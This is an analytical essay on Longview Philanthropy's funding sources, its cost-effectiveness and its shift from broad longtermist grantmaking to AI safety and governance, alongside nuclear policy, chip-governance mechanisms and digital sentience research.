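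The FTX grant raised a similar but more acute problem. Effective Ventures disclosed that, in the year Longview joined it, one of its trustees was also the chief executive of the FTX Foundation. The head of a major funder therefore helped govern the charity that legally housed Longview.

There are good reasons to worry less about this dependence. Open Philanthropy gains little from paying for an adviser that only repeats its views, and it has reason to want other donors who can spot its errors. A large grant that lasts several years can also give an organisation more freedom to disagree than a small one that must be renewed every year. Longview has other supporters too, but outsiders don't know how much they give, so they can't tell whether it could survive losing its largest supporter.

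I think the free service is better than commissions, and that the concern about one funder is reasonable but unproven. There is no known case of Open Philanthropy changing a Longview recommendation. Longview could address much of the concern by publishing each large funder's share of its operating budget and the number of projects it has recommended after Open Philanthropy declined them.

### The cost of each dollar directed

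One rough way to judge Longview is to compare its costs with the money it directs. Open Philanthropy's two general-support totals and its education grants add up to about $20.6 million. That is about 15% of the more than $140 million that Longview had directed from 2018 to late 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

The calculation is unreliable even as a measure of cost. It leaves out what other supporters paid, including all the costs of the early years, and it may include money that Longview will spend after 2025. The percentage also depends heavily on the date chosen. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 alone, so the total at the end of 2024 was probably about $90 million, and the same $20.6 million would have been 23% of that total.

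A more basic problem is that the ratio ignores what would have happened without the advice. A fairer calculation would be:

*net benefit = (money directed) × (extra good per dollar due to the advice) − (operating cost) × (good that a dollar could do elsewhere)*

If one unit is the good that a dollar of operating money could do elsewhere, Longview's 15% cost ratio means that it breaks even when its advice adds about 0.15 units to each dollar it directs. If clients would otherwise have spent the money on luxuries, and their grants do as much good per dollar as the operating money could, the advice adds a full unit per dollar and the net benefit is about 119 million units. If they would have funded nearly the same projects anyway, and the advice adds only 0.05 units per dollar, the net loss is nearly 14 million units at the same cost ratio.

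A low ratio can be a bad sign, because Longview could lower it by checking grants less carefully, or by working only with donors who had already decided to give and needed little help.

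## How AI safety and governance became the main focus

Most of Longview's grantmaking staff now work on AI. They mainly cover AI safety, meaning technical work to make AI systems behave as intended, and AI governance, meaning work on the laws, policies and institutions that control those systems. Longview seems to have begun with the long-term future in general and moved to AI later, although AI was among its interests from early on. This account fits the dated evidence better than the alternative, which is that AI was the priority from the start and Longview only later built the staff to match.

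### From future generations to emerging technology

The first account relies mostly on the example of Delo, who had funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI by 2019. But AI was only one of four dangers in his pledge letter, and Longview's other early work was just as varied. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* illustrates how the organization chooses a field with the example of vaccine technology, which it was looking into "even before COVID-19".

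From December 2021 to July 2022, the EA Forum entry on Longview listed three core focus areas: existential risk, institutions for future generations, and global priorities research (academic work on which problems matter most). AI would have come under existential risk, along with pandemics and nuclear war. Forum users can edit these entries, so the wording may not be Longview's own, but other descriptions from the time are similar. In August 2022, Giving What We Can's *Simran Dhaliwal* (2022) presented Longview as "funding projects to save future generations", and the interview covered longtermist events and a media grants programme.

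Descriptions of Longview's work then changed in stages. While Longview was part of Effective Ventures, the 80,000 Hours job board described its work as "safely navigating emerging technologies and fostering a society with a more long-term outlook". By January 2025 the Forum entry listed emerging technology as the core priority, with AI first, then biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Global priorities research had moved to a list of other things Longview had funded, alongside global health and animal welfare. By June 2026, when Longview advertised for a *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, it had grantmaking programmes only in AI and nuclear weapons policy.

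Cargill's 2023 TED talk covered many causes besides AI, but it is weak evidence about where Longview thought the next million dollars should go. Cargill asked what the world could do if the richest 1% gave 10%, and proposed spending on poverty, pandemics, clean energy and nuclear risk, among other things. Longview Philanthropy's *What if the 1% gave 10%?* estimates that this would raise $3.5 trillion. AI safety was a tiny field in 2023, so even someone who cared about AI above everything else would have needed many other causes to spend that much.

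### The nuclear programme came first

Longview's first known programme on a single risk was on nuclear weapons. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (Harris, 2022) explained that the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, was winding down its nuclear work and would finish in 2023. By one count MacArthur had provided 54% of the field's $51.9 million in grants in 2018, and by another 45% of $81 million, so its exit would remove roughly $28 million to $36 million a year. Longview saw a chance to support good people who were about to lose their funding, and to steer the field towards the worst risks.

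Longview began considering grants in December 2021. It first gave $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American policy organisation, mainly to develop policies that make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. It also recruited Carl Robichaud, who had run the second-largest nuclear grant programme, at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, until August 2021.

In March 2022 Longview was planning a team of two for nuclear weapons and hiring one more grantmaker for all other existential risks. This is some evidence that AI was not yet its settled priority. It isn't decisive, because Longview could have thought AI more important but seen a bigger gap in nuclear policy, as Open Philanthropy was already a large funder of AI work.

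Longview expected the programme to make up to $10 million in grants at first. In December 2022, it added a note to Harris's announcement saying the amount was "to be determined as we seek new funders". FTX had gone bankrupt the month before. The note didn't name FTX, but the timing makes a connection likely.

### The fund shared with Giving What We Can

In August 2022 Longview and Giving What We Can launched the public Longtermism Fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, recounts that Giving What We Can had the idea, asked Longview to choose the grants, and wrote the fund's public reports. In November 2023 Longview took full ownership and the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend told donors that the new name brought no material change to the grants. The name no longer mentioned longtermism, but the fund had not yet fully shifted its focus to technology, since it was still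 making fewer AI grants than the Long-Term Future Fund, a similar fund run by EA Funds.

Townsend's evaluation for Giving What We Can was favourable. Longview had a wide network of expert advisers and usually considered the case against a grant. For one technical grant, its staff consulted two independent advisers and made later payments depend on the first year's results. Townsend also checked one older grant against Longview's forecasts and found that the recipient had met or exceeded them.

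The criticisms were fairly mild. Longview investigated some grants much less thoroughly than others and checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. It also had no fixed standard for grants, though Townsend came to think that ranking the options was reasonable for a funder making so few. The public reports left out the arguments against each grant, an omission Townsend blamed largely on Giving What We Can.

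Giving What We Can's evaluation is decent evidence that Longview's process was careful, but it offers little evidence about whether the grants made the world safer. Giving What We Can had helped to create the fund it was judging, and both organisations belonged to Effective Ventures at the time of the review, as Townsend disclosed. The researchers had about ten working days for each organisation they reviewed, saw only some of the files, and had little expertise in catastrophic risk. They concluded that the grants were "plausibly highly cost-effective" and found no clear reason to prefer either fund, so they planned to split their own catastrophic risk fund's money equally between the two. Townsend also warned that a gift to Longview's fund was more likely to displace money from Open Philanthropy or from Longview's own clients.

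The fund has since closed, though it could accept donations already in progress until 30 September 2026. Over its lifetime it granted more than $3.5 million, with money from over 2,000 donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

### A grant for the EU AI Act

By 2024, the fund had moved a long way towards AI. Longview Philanthropy listed the fund's largest new grant that year, $733,000 for six European civil society organisations, as "emergency support" for work on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This was more than half of the new grant money listed for the year, and most of the other recipients also worked at least partly on AI.

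Such a grant was probably meant to help small charities take part while the law was being drafted. A law covering the whole European market can bind companies everywhere that want to sell there, and its drafters settle many important details in a short time. AI companies can pay for lobbyists throughout, but a small charity may run out of money while those details are being decided. An average of about $122,000 per group would pay for one or two people during that time.

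Longview's staff normally start with a longlist, pick the best projects, and ask what would happen without the grant and why it might fail. Longview recommends a project to donors only if at least two staff members consider it exceptional. The written recommendation includes predictions that staff can later compare with what happened.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. It places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models and extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones, which is roughly what a funder worried about catastrophe would have wanted. Governments, companies and many other campaigners also shaped the law, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the six groups. A good test would be to check whether the passages they argued for changed between drafts.

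### The Frontier AI Fund and advice for smaller donors

Longview's AI work grew much faster after it launched the private Frontier AI Fund in late 2024. By June 2025 the fund had raised about $9 million. By September it had raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. In nine months it had granted about three times as much as the public fund had in four years.

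Longview sends reports on its larger fund only to donors and to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. In November 2025 it said that private reporting lets it support confidential or riskier projects. Some policy work probably needs discretion, but as a result outsiders can hardly study this fund at all, though they can study the smaller one in some detail.

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, whose main clients give over $1 million a year, also began offering its AI grant recommendations to people who give more than $100,000 a year and already accept the case for AI work. Longview argued that money from these smaller donors could be "several times more valuable" than money from existing donors because it could fill funding gaps. For example, some projects can't rely on the largest funders for their whole budget, and others can accept money only from donors in a particular country. The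 claim is plausible for such projects, but Longview gave no calculation for it.

At the time of that announcement, the AI team had two people, Aidan O'Gara and Zach Freitas-Groff. Longview expected to enter 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones. Longview's team page now lists ten people in AI grantmaking, including a chief of staff, and still four in nuclear policy.

### US policy, chips and digital sentience

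American policy is one of the AI programme's main priorities. In June 2026 Longview was hiring up to three more grantmakers for it, preferably in Washington. They would need to follow issues such as the oversight of advanced models, independent audits, export controls on chips, and state laws.

Longview also funds hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or around AI chips that check or enforce rules on how people use them. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, it planned to spend $2 million to $10 million on research, prototypes and attempts to break them. One of the designs checks where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply:

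*greatest possible distance = (signal speed × time until the reply) ÷ 2*

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within about 500 km. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster. Another design would slow a chip down unless it held a valid licence, and a third would limit how fast data can leave a machine, so that a thief couldn't quickly copy a valuable model.

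Longview thinks such devices would mainly deter people who cheat only when they expect to get away with it. A hostile government that didn't mind being caught could probably defeat them. The devices could also threaten freedom, since whoever issued the licences would have great power over computing. Longview therefore favours local or decentralised enforcement and designs that reveal as little as possible, for example which country a chip is in but not its exact location.

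Digital sentience is the possible capacity of AI systems to have experiences, such as pleasure or suffering. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (Freitas-Groff, 2025) announced funding for research on it from a group made up of Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. A second call, which closed in July 2026, also covered the legal position of AI systems (Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*). This work belongs to the AI programme, but its main purpose differs from that of AI safety because it concerns what people might owe to AI systems as well as what those systems might do to people.

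One commenter on Longview's November 2025 post endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund. The commenter feared that building the field would mostly attract people interested in whether today's AIs are conscious, and that few of them would work on which digital minds should exist in the far future. The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was the goal, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to reach it. Another participant added that society will settle the matter politically, so a community with a good reputation must exist first. That seems partly right, but it depends on the new researchers eventually taking up the long-term questions.

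### How much money went to AI

The money Longview directed in 2025 went to more than 50 projects, including nuclear ones. In a June 2025 advert for an *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, Longview said it expected "tens of millions of dollars" to go to AI that year. It also said it had "directly influenced or moved" more than $120 million since 2018, which may be a looser measure than money directed. It hoped to reach more than $100 million a year.

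Longview's announcement of its AI recommendations does not include the Longterm Wiki's later total of $140 million or a reported $89 million for AI, so the AI figure remains unconfirmed. That figure affects which of the two accounts is more plausible. If AI received $89 million of the $140 million, including $40 million in 2025, then it had already received about $49 million of the roughly $90 million directed before 2025. Longview's giving would then have changed much less than its descriptions and staff. A yearly breakdown by cause would settle this.

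### Why the focus changed

Longview has explained why it works on AI, but doesn't seem to have explained why AI overtook its earlier areas. Its *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 14% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction. A few very worried respondents can raise such an average considerably. Longview's grantmaking page also points to recent systems with abilities once thought unique to humans.

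Faster AI progress is therefore the cause that Longview's own statements best support. The timing also fits, since Longview's emphasis on technology, and then on AI, grew in the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But it can't be the whole explanation, because other funders saw the same progress and not all of them reorganised around it.

Donor interest probably explains why growth was so fast in 2025. Longview held a dinner or group session for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of a technology company two months later, and the Frontier AI Fund then more than doubled over the summer. Longview created its new service for people who were already convinced about AI, which suggests that it was responding to demand. But it also spends much of its time teaching other donors about AI, so it may have created some of that demand itself.

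The new staff seem to be more a result of the shift to AI than its cause. The fund had already raised millions when the AI team had only two people, and most of the hiring came afterwards. But ten AI specialists will find more AI projects than any other kind, so the team could now sustain the focus on AI even if the original reasons for it weakened.

The evidence that funders' preferences led Longview to focus on AI is circumstantial. Open Philanthropy made its largest known grant to Longview in October 2024, just before the Frontier AI Fund opened. But the grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy had previously funded both nuclear grantmaking and an AI policy project with the OECD. The grant may have helped Longview expand without determining its direction.

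Losing FTX's money could have raised AI's share of the funding by shrinking the nuclear plans. FTX's collapse may also have made "longtermism" a less attractive label, because its founder had been the best-known donor to longtermist causes, and the fund dropped the word a year later. Both explanations are guesses. The nuclear programme survived and later grew, so the collapse probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

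### Does AI crowd out other causes?

An adviser has limited staff and a limited amount of each donor's attention, so more work on AI can mean less on everything else. The clearest example at Longview Philanthropy is biosecurity, which has no separate team. Longview still named biological threats among its concerns in August 2026, and two of the four endorsements on its home page praised its work on pandemics or biological weapons, while none mentioned AI. Even the nuclear programme now gives particular attention to how AI affects nuclear weapons.

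The other fields could use more money. Longview helped found the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders whose first call drew nearly 500 applications. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the group awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the over $68 million in promising proposals.

Longview doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to a reply is in the public fund's 2022 grant report. By Townsend's summary, the fund supported a range of causes but might stop doing so if one proved notably and persistently more cost-effective. On that view, an impartial adviser should move money to AI when AI grants achieve more. But Longview would have to compare the value of preventing different catastrophes that have never happened, and Townsend found even a comparison between two similar funds too uncertain to make.

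The objection is also weaker for a donor who made a fortune in technology and wants to give only to AI safety, because that giving takes no money from nuclear policy. It is stronger for a newcomer who asks Longview which problems matter most. The answer could determine where hundreds of millions go, and it will now come from an organisation with ten AI grantmakers, four nuclear ones and no biosecurity team.
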